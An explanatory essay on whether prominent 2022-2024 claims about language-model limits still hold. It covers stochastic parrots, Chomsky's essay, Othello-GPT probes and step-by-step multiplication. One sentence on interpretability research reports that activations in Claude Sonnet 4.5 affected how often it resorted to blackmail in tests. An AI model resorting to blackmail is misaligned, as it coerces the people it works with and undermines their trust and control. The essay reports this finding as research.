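# How well 2022 to 2024 public claims about language model limits have aged

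## The claims and how to judge them

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models. Between 2022 and 2024, as the technology spread from laboratories to the public, a number of well-known scientists, linguists and commentators claimed that these models could not understand language, reason, plan, find anything new, learn about the physical world from text, or go on improving with size. These are categorical claims, meaning that they deny that a kind of system has an ability at all, rather than calling the ability weak or erratic. The dispute is not over. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun,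 who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in April 2026 that large language models are not the future of AI.

### From next-token prediction to agents

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give perhaps 0.8 to "tea", 0.15 to "coffee" and almost nothing to "gravel". In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text said "tea", the loss in this example is 0.22. If the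 model had given "tea" a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Researchers call this auto-regressive generation, a term that appears in several of the claims.

A model can complete "17 × 6 =" with 102 because the line was common in its training text or because it has acquired some way of multiplying, and the output looks the same either way. Even critics partly accept the second explanation. In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Browning and LeCun acknowledged that prediction brings some genuine understanding, because a puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a system that regularly guesses right must have picked up a skill. They thought this understanding was shallow, and much of the argument has been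 about how shallow it is.

OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, was the first of these models to become widely known. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) showed that a user could give it a task by describing it in text, with no further training. It still worked by continuing a passage of text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training a model further on people's example answers and ratings so that it would follow instructions and hold a conversation. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was much stronger.

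By then researchers had noticed that models did better on many problems when they wrote out the steps. Melanie Mitchell's *Can Large Language Models Reason?* describes how adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised scores on several tests. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used reasoning model, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning makes attempts that earn a reward more likely. o1 could write thousands of tokens before answering, whereas the ChatGPT of 2022 began its answer at once.

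The agents of 2025 and 2026 add tools, such as a code interpreter, a browser or a proof checker, which a language model uses in a loop. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This lets it respond to a failed test or a rejected proof step. All of these systems still produce one token at a time, but in 2022 "language model" usually meant a system that answered immediately and without tools, and by 2026 it often means something else.

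### What a test score can hide

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Random guessing earns about 25%. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, compared with roughly 90% for experts in each field.

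Such numbers can overstate a model's ability. One cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Mitchell cites an informal check by Horace He, who gave GPT-4 twenty programming problems. It solved all ten published before its training data ended and none of the ten published afterwards. Another cause is shortcuts, cues that let a model answer correctly without the skill being tested. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. An early language model called BERT came close to human performance, but researchers found that words such as "not" hinted at the correct answer. When those cues were removed, BERT performed at about the level of random guessing.

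Scores can also make a model look worse than it is, a problem researchers have been slower to worry about. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, pointed out that some test sets contain only questions that a particular model has already got wrong. That model will score zero on them however able it is, and closely related models will also do badly. A paper can also describe a model's weaknesses accurately but be out of date when it is published, because newer models already exist. Bowman sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. Five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018, and none studied a model newer than the summer of 2019.

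### Three meanings of "cannot plan"

In the claim "language models cannot plan", planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal, such as stacking blocks in a required order. The claim may mean that the model just tested fails at this, that no model trained in this way will ever manage it, or that no machine will.

A claim about only the model tested is sound if the test was fair and the claim names the model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. Later models can't make that result false, but we can't infer much from it about how they will perform.

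To claim that a whole class of models cannot do something, one needs a reason why failure follows from the training or the design. A long run of failures is suggestive, but the next model may be larger or trained on something different. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce each token whether the question is easy or hard. One clear success by any model in the class would refute a claim of this sort, so it matters a good deal which models the class includes. Kambhampati and colleagues remark in a footnote that training a model on step-by-step data changes the nature of the training. Read strictly, that puts o1 outside the class, so nothing o1 does could refute the claim. Most people who repeated "language models cannot plan" would not have made that distinction.

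A claim that no machine can do something would need an argument about computation itself or about minds. For planning, the claim is false, because conventional planning software solves these block puzzles, and Kambhampati and colleagues use such software to check the models' answers. Hardly any of the sceptics meant such a broad claim. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) used the most absolute wording of the period in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*. They wrote that machine understanding "has not and will not — and, we submit, cannot" arrive while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field, but in the same passage they also wrote that machines may one day surpass human minds.

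Problems arise when evidence for one meaning of a claim is used to support another. In an example Bowman traces, Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that a simple algorithm could alter reading-comprehension questions to fool the best systems of the time, but not people. An award-winning 2020 paper cited this result as a fact about "current deep learning systems" (those built on many-layered neural networks), although models from 2019 had already halved the error rate. As a rule of thumb, Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

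The same person's claims can also differ in scope. In a tweet quoted by Gizmodo, LeCun said that "current" auto-regressive models can neither reason nor plan. He had written with Browning that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he made a claim about people, saying that they learn most of what they know from observing and handling the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, wrote in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the method was perhaps already nearing diminishing returns. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind. The essay supports both descriptions,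 but they require quite different tests.

### Four verdicts

Suppose, as an invented example, that a critic said in 2022 that language models cannot put a hundred names in alphabetical order. The models of that year scrambled the list, but those of 2025 got it right. If she meant only the models she had tested, her claim is *outdated*, because it was true of them but is false of later ones. If she meant that no model trained on text would ever do it, her claim is *refuted*. If models were still scrambling the list in 2026, her claim would instead be *standing*, which means that the evidence still supports it, not that anyone has proved it. But if she answers that the new models only imitate sorting, and that no list could show otherwise, her claim is *untestable as stated*, because she has given no observation that would count against it.

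Real cases are harder to judge. A model might sort the list by writing and running a three-line program. That answers a critic who said nobody could build a reliable sorter around a model, but not one who said models cannot sort by themselves. If a model succeeds one time in eight, "cannot" is literally false, but the critic very likely meant "cannot be trusted to", so it is fairer to test that claim. Some claims are explicitly about reliability. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns that there is never any guarantee that code written by a language model is correct, and no number of correct programs would contradict that.

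It is also hard to say which claims are untestable. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, or text without the things it refers to, has no way to learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument under some definitions of "meaning", but notes that it does not predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks.

### Which claims, and who made them

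The claims in the table are public, datable and attributable to named people, and were influential enough for others to repeat or dispute them. Two come from papers published before 2022, Bender and Koller's and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). These papers supplied much of the vocabulary later critics used. Another entry is the title of a 2022 workshop paper by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and two co-authors, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*.

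Choosing claims this way favours bold ones. Mitchell's more cautious statement that a general capacity for abstract reasoning in these models "still needs to be systematically demonstrated" is not widely repeated and could hardly have aged badly. Every row of the table involves at least one of five people (Bender, Chomsky, Kambhampati, LeCun and Marcus), and four of the fourteen rows come from a single essay, so the table is a poor guide to what the field believed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 active language researchers in May and June 2022. It found that 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, although respondents guessed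 on average that 47% would think so. The sample was about 5% of those eligible and leaned towards Twitter users. Still, the results fit the paper's warning that researchers get a distorted picture of their own field because prominent and controversial voices get the most attention.

Starting with denials also biases the list. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet* predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, had retested GPT-3 on questions it got wrong in 2020. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had devised tests of the model with Marcus, objected in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) that retesting only failures can detect improvement but never deterioration. Davis did find some deterioration. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly counted the frogs on a log after two left and three joined, but in 2022 it got the sum wrong. A list of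 claims about what models cannot do has the same defect, because it can show where sceptics were wrong but not where enthusiasts were. A list of enthusiasts' claims might open with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016, as Marcus reminded his readers, that people should stop training radiologists.

| Speaker | Date | Short wording | Apparent scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | July 2020 | A system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning" | Any system trained only on text |
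| Bender and colleagues | 2021 | Language models are "stochastic parrots" | Language models as a class |
| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | GPT-3 cannot "reason about the most basic everyday phenomena" | GPT-3 |
| Chomsky and colleagues | March 2023 | "Incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" | ChatGPT and similar programs |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | 2022 | "Large language models still can't plan" | As worded, the whole class |
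| Kambhampati and colleagues | February 2024 | "Cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification" | Auto-regressive models without outside checkers |
| Chomsky and colleagues | March 2023 | Perhaps useful "in some narrow domains" | Machine learning programs like ChatGPT |
| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | Good at interpolating, but "frequently stumble when confronted with novelty" | Deep learning; hedged |
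| Chomsky and colleagues | March 2023 | "Does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws" | Machine learning |
| Browning and LeCun | 2022 | "Will never approximate human intelligence" | Any system trained on language alone |
| LeCun, on the Lex Fridman Podcast | March 2024 | Most human knowledge comes from the world, "not through language" | By implication, anything that learns only from text |
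| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | "Perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" | Scaling in deep learning; hedged |
| Marcus, in Nautilus | March 2022 | "Just not good enough" where one error can cost a life | Deep learning in high-stakes uses |
| Kambhampati, in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* | March 2024 | "Never any guarantee" that generated code is correct | Language models as a class |

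## The claim that language models repeat text without understanding it

Many of the other claims about what models can't do rely on this one, because someone who believes that a model only recombines text it has seen will readily accept that it can't reason, plan or discover anything. Four texts did much to spread the idea: the octopus paper of 2020, the "stochastic parrots" paper of 2021, and two essays from early 2023, one by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and one by Noam Chomsky and two colleagues. All four combine an argument about what understanding is with predictions about what models will get wrong, and test results are evidence only about the predictions.

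### The octopus and the bear

Computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the octopus argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, the paper grew out of a 2018 Twitter argument and won an award at a leading language-technology conference in 2020.

Bender and Koller define form as whatever we can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to achieve by saying it. In their terms, understanding a sentence means getting from its form to that intent, and pretraining supplies only form.

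In the story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. He is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, he can predict how B will answer A, so he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks, he can reply with praise, because praise followed similar messages in the past, and A reads a sensible meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot send anything useful because he has never connected "bear" or "stick" with any object.

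The conclusion about meaning follows from the definitions alone. The bear example adds a prediction that the missing connection to the world will sooner or later show in the answers. Bender and Koller tested this on GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3. They gave it A's plea for help and the words "Three plus five equals", and it produced nonsense for both. They argued that the sum was beyond any pure language model, and that more text would not help, since the octopus could already listen for as long as he liked.

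Evidence in one of the best-known sceptical essays refutes the prediction about arithmetic. Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, reported that GPT-3 almost always gave the right answer when adding or subtracting two-digit numbers. The claim covers GPT-3 because it was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. Later chatbots are also trained on people's ratings, images and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller allowed that text combined with some link to the world might teach meaning. A defender can therefore argue that the claim doesn't cover the chatbots of 2026.

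### Parrots and photocopies

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is mostly about problems such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in web text. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage on why machine-written text seems coherent. Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors wrote that a language model stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to probabilities, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply it themselves. They added that the text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Whether a network can have intentions is a philosophical question, but researchers can partly test whether it contains a model of the world by examining its inner workings.

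The 2021 paper argued for its description, but others soon used the phrase as if it settled the question. Aaronson, a computer scientist, was working on AI safety at OpenAI when he wrote *On being wrong about AI*, a December 2023 blog post. In it, he recalled people ridiculing him for not seeing that GPT-3 was "just a stochastic parrot", no different from the ELIZA chatbot of the 1960s.

Chiang's comparison is more precise. In 2013 a German construction company found that its Xerox photocopier was changing the numbers on floor plans. To save space, the copier stored similar-looking patches of an image once and reused them, so three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres. Chiang proposed that ChatGPT does something similar to the text of the web, keeping the gist, discarding the exact words and filling the gaps with plausible guesses. On this view, a compression scheme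 that has discarded 99% of the original would be expected to produce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

Chiang also gave the best argument against his own view. Suppose a file contains a million worked sums. Compressing it as much as possible would probably mean working out the rules of arithmetic and storing a calculator program, which would also solve sums that were never in the file. Enough compression may therefore require something like understanding. Chiang argued that GPT-3 had not got that far. Its accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1, although many web pages explain how to do so.

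This claim is about one model, and it is outdated. The systems of 2026 do five-digit addition easily, and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November of that year. Chiang also said he would drop the analogy if models started producing text good enough to train new models, which he suspected would take a major breakthrough. Four months later, Microsoft researchers described a small programming model trained partly on textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 had written. That at least partly meets his condition, though training a smaller model on a larger one's output is easier than getting a model to improve on its own source material. Neither development removes hallucinations, which his analogy explains rather well.

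### Chomsky's examples

Chomsky and colleagues argued that the mark of intelligence is explanation, and that machine learning offers only description and prediction. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. Explaining the fall also requires saying what would have happened otherwise, for example that the apple would have stayed put without gravity.

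Their linguistic example was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't reason with John. They thought a program might wrongly take it to mean that John refuses to talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They wrote that the right reading "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". They did not report testing the sentence on ChatGPT or any other program. Current chatbots give the right reading and can explain the grammar behind it. They can also say correctly what would happen to the apple without gravity. These results refute what this part of the essay claimed about the limits of training on data.

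The essay's most interesting claim was that ChatGPT and similar programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky, one of its authors, has long argued that people are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024 by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on artificial versions of it. They scrambled the word order in some versions, and in others moved a verb's ending a fixed number of words to the right, a rule based on counting that no known human language uses. The models learned ordinary English more easily, so the claim of equal facility is wrong. But the gap was large only for scrambled text and much smaller for the counting rule, so the models don't seem to have the strict limit that Chomsky attributes to people.

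The essay's only ChatGPT output comes from an exchange about whether making Mars habitable would be moral. ChatGPT listed arguments on both sides and declined to give a view, which the three writers took as a sign of "the moral indifference born of unintelligence". But they also blamed ChatGPT's programmers for crudely restricting what it could say about controversial subjects. If the programmers caused the evasion, it is weak evidence about what a language model can do.

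### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, published nine absurd questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. They appeared in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, a 2022 essay for The Economist. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. It also said that fried eggs usually eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a grain of salt would break the Andromeda galaxy into infinitely many parts. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind them. He thought that systems with sight, hearing and bodies might one day recognise such absurdities.

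Critics replied that GPT-3 was continuing a document in which every question got a straight answer. In *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, Willison (2022) passed on another user's remedy of telling the model in advance to answer "yo be real" to any nonsense question. The results were mixed. With this instruction, GPT-3 rejected a question about how a poppycock reveals its inner confabulation. But in the comments under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a LessWrong forum post, one user reported that it also rejected a reasonable question about President Harding's great-grandparents. Davis, the computer scientist who had tracked GPT-3's errors since 2020, ran a similar test. GPT-3 rejected a question about the prophet Amos' pet lobster but answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on a driver's licence.

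One commenter explained why the warning makes the test much easier. Suppose one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a given question is nonsense, a model needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If the warning has already raised the chance to one in three, evidence eight times as likely is enough. An odd pairing of words, such as "Obama" with "prime number", might provide that evidence even if the model understands neither. Hofstadter's version, which a model had to pass without a warning, was therefore the better test.

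ChatGPT apparently handled Hofstadter's nonsense questions correctly later in 2022. Commenters on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* reported that it needed no special instruction. It was still text-only, without the senses Hofstadter had thought might be needed. Its extra training on human ratings probably helped, since this rewards a model for correcting a false premise, while a model trained only to predict text tends to accept it. Hofstadter's description of GPT-3 was accurate for the way he questioned it, but it is outdated as a description of language models.

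By the following summer he had changed his mind about much more than nine questions. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he described the change as traumatic, because some of his "most core beliefs about the world" were collapsing. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to approach the human mind. He was most surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction. He had never thought that deep thinking could come from such a design, and he added, "that just shows that I'm naive". His reversal shows that the earlier confidence had little basis, but it is not an experiment, and it had limits. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as saying that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities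 on the world.

### Looking for a board inside the network

A model's answers alone cannot settle whether it relies on surface statistics, meaning a long list of correlations between words with no representation of what the words are about. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network instead. They chose the board game Othello, a world small enough to check completely. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

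Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network, which they called Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, such as F4 or D6, using 60 possible tokens. The network learned to predict the next move without being given the rules, a picture of the board or even the information that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new network on the rest. Its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%.

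Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a sequence. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network.

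A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers changed the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one. The network's predicted moves then fit the altered position, as they should if it chose its moves from this inner board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorized any games.

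Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello network stores squares as "mine" and "yours" relative to the player about to move, and that a simpler probe, which only takes weighted sums, can read them with 99.6% accuracy. They also found that from the middle of the game onwards, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably uses shortcuts alongside the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them recovered the layout of the board.

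Othello-GPT refutes the claim that next-token prediction can yield only surface statistics. It shows that such training can produce a representation of the process behind the text, and that the network can use that representation. It does not establish how often this happens in models trained on ordinary language, which is much harder to determine.

### Newer evidence from inside models

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) produced the best evidence for the sceptics' side in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have found this easy. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the data they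 used. The network was therefore an example of what Chomsky and colleagues had complained about, a program that predicts the motion of bodies without Newton's laws. In Othello, their networks tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the position of the discs.

The two findings about Othello are compatible. A network can have an internal representation of the board that influences its moves and still rely on cruder features when trained for a new task. Both results are reasons not to treat a "world model" as something a network either has or lacks.

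Some of the evidence for inner models is also weaker than it first looked. Researchers had shown that probes could read the locations of cities and the lifetimes of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2, a 2023 language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors, an older technique that doesn't process sentences and gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. These vectors still accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in places' coordinates, compared with roughly 90% for Llama-2. Using vectors for whole Wikipedia entries instead of single words closed most of the gap. Texts about nearby places share vocabulary, so a probe can find a rough map in word associations alone.

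This weakens arguments that rest only on what a probe can read. It doesn't apply to experiments in which researchers change the activations and see the behaviour change, which Barenholtz expressly excluded. By his account, a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found patterns of activation that matched the emotions of characters in stories and also affected the model's own behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail in tests. Static vectors could explain much of what was read from the activations in that study too, but they can't explain the effect on behaviour. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) includes both requirements in its definition of a world model. Researchers must be able to recover the property from inside the network, and the property must contribute to the predictions.

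Current language models meet that standard unevenly. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) examined prompts that give words entirely new meanings. Models with downloadable weights often encoded the new meanings in their activations but then failed to use them in a task. The leading reasoning models sometimes succeeded, though imperfectly. The September paper found that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use information they had encoded but not used. So in some of these failures, the model has a representation but doesn't use it, which the comparisons to a parrot and a photocopier would not lead anyone to expect.

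### Bender's position in 2026

Bender has not softened her position. In an article dated January 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*, she describes large language models as "synthetic media generating machines" that output text (Bender, 2026). She argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. Protein-folding software, chess programs and chatbots are separate systems built for separate purposes, and she thinks the shared label creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She also objects to researchers treating a high score on a collection of tests as proof of general language understanding.

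Her warning about the label is fair, and so is her point about test scores. But "media generating" describes only the machine's output, and the best reply to her starts with how the machine produces it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls Othello-GPT a "compelling affirmative example" of a system that tracks something beyond its text, and illustrates it with a counterpart to the octopus. An animal overhears your Othello games and starts calling out legal moves. If you found that it had laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid matching your board, you would naturally conclude that it follows the game and bases its calls on the seeds, not just on memory. Li and colleagues did the equivalent of moving a seed when they altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, and the model's predicted moves changed.

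Bender and Koller could accept all of this and still reasonably argue that the network doesn't understand what Othello is. The lists of moves determine how the squares relate to one another, but they contain no information that the squares are parts of a wooden board or that two people are playing for fun. A network can recover the structure of a world from text and still lack any link between that structure and the things it represents.

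Whether that link is necessary for understanding depends on the definition. In everyday life, we judge that a student understands fractions when she can solve new problems, explain her steps and notice when a question makes no sense. By that standard, right answers are evidence of understanding. The evidence is weak when the answer might be in the training data and strong when the problem is new, and finding a mechanism inside the network strengthens it further. This evidence refutes the claim that language models only repeat text, with no model of anything behind it. The claim that a system trained only on form cannot grasp meaning is untestable as stated, because by Bender and Koller's definition the octopus would have understood nothing even if its instructions had helped A make a spear and kill the bear.

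## The claim that they cannot reason

Reasoning is easier to test than the octopus argument, which test scores can't settle. Critics argued that language models are like someone who has only memorised sums and does badly on ones she has never seen. On this view, the models match each problem to patterns in their training data, so a small change to the problem can make them fail.

Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, wrote that language models generalise by similarity, doing best near their training examples, and never learn a method that works for every number. He thought a hybrid with other software might do so, but "LLMs on their own remain stuck". Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper mostly from Apple, hypothesised that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. Kambhampati's point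 about the fixed time per token provided a proposed mechanism for this inability to reason. Konstantine Arkoudas, who tried GPT-4 on 21 problems, used the harshest wording, writing in August 2023 that it "at present is utterly incapable of reasoning" (quoted in Language Log's *LLMs can't reason?*).

### Why the inference was fair

Mitchell left the question open, but her essay *Can Large Language Models Reason?* collected some of the best evidence for the critics. In one study she describes, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 familiar tasks with one rule changed. GPT-4 was very good at predicting what code in the programming language Python would print, but much worse when told to imagine that Python numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, a change a human programmer would adjust to easily. It also did much worse on a chess task when the researchers swapped the starting positions of the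 knights and bishops. In another study, Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in their training text, although the same rules apply to rare ones.

These results came from different tasks, included the strongest model available and fitted what people knew about how models learn, so it was reasonable to conclude that the models relied heavily on memory. Concluding that they relied only on memory was less reasonable, because GPT-4 often beat chance on the altered tasks. Wu and colleagues themselves inferred that some reasoning carried over, and that memorisation and reasoning lie on a continuum.

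### Multiplying without paper

Multiplication is a good test because adding digits makes it harder without changing the rules. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit products right and GPT-4 got 59%. To test whether the models just lacked practice, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions gave the same result, as did two much longer training runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000.

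The worked solutions also contained signs of memorisation. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit ones, a size missing from its training, 82.3% of the solutions that reached the correct answer had a mistake in the steps. Dziri and colleagues concluded that producing one token after another is "a fundamental challenge" and that telling a model to work step by step cannot resolve it.

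Multiplication shows why steps matter. To answer 62 × 79 at once, a network has to find 60 × 70 = 4,200, 60 × 9 = 540, 2 × 70 = 140 and 2 × 9 = 18, and add them to get 4,898. It has to do all this in a fixed number of layers before it writes anything. The last digit is easy because it depends only on the 2 and the 9, and the first is fairly easy to guess. The middle digits are harder because they depend on every digit of both numbers, and longer numbers produce more of them.

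If the model writes out its steps, it can first calculate 9 × 62 = 558 and then 70 × 62 = 4,340. Both results are now in the text, so the network can read them when it produces the next token, and only one addition remains. Kambhampati was right that each token takes the same time, but a model that writes out its work can use more tokens, and so do more calculation, on a harder question.

The steps must still be small enough for the network, and it must carry them out correctly. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network of about 10.6 million parameters for which one step was too large. Given 983 × 43, it correctly worked out parts such as 900 × 40 = 36,000, but it couldn't add all the parts together in a single line, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives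 an example of a step carried out incorrectly. Asked for 62 × 79, a small Chinese model called Qwen3-8B correctly wrote 558 and 4,340, then gave their sum as 4,858. After reinforcement learning, it gave the correct sum, 4,898.

Reinforcement learning helps because it rewards correct answers. Pretraining rewards text that resembles what people write, but people often skip steps. Suppose a model tries 62 × 79 eight times and gets the correct answer, 4,898, five times. A program checks the answers, and training then makes the tokens in the five correct attempts more likely and those in the other three less likely. Over many problems, this favours habits that lead to correct answers, such as writing down carries, checking a sum and starting again after a mistake. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 had no chance to learn to start again after a mistake, because the worked solutions it was trained on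 came from a computer program and contained no mistakes.

This also weakens the mathematical argument in *Faith and Fate*. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, a chain of n steps is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 37% for a 1% error rate and 100 steps. Dziri and colleagues also allowed for a probability of at most c of recovering from a mistake. They proved that for long calculations the chance of failure approaches at least 1 − c/(c + ε). They assumed that c was far smaller than ε, which makes failure almost certain. But a model that checks its work can have a much larger c. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the theorem guarantees only that the failure rate approaches at least 10%.

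*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared the same models with different amounts of written reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Multiplication, most reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% |
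| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% |

GPT-5 went from failing most of the problems to solving almost all of them. The other models improved less, so writing more does not guarantee success. Most models now score above 90% on three-digit products, the original test, even without written steps, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), although the leading models still fail on five-digit products when they have to answer at once. Small models remain weak. *Close enough?* (2026) reports 26.5% accuracy on three-digit products for models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

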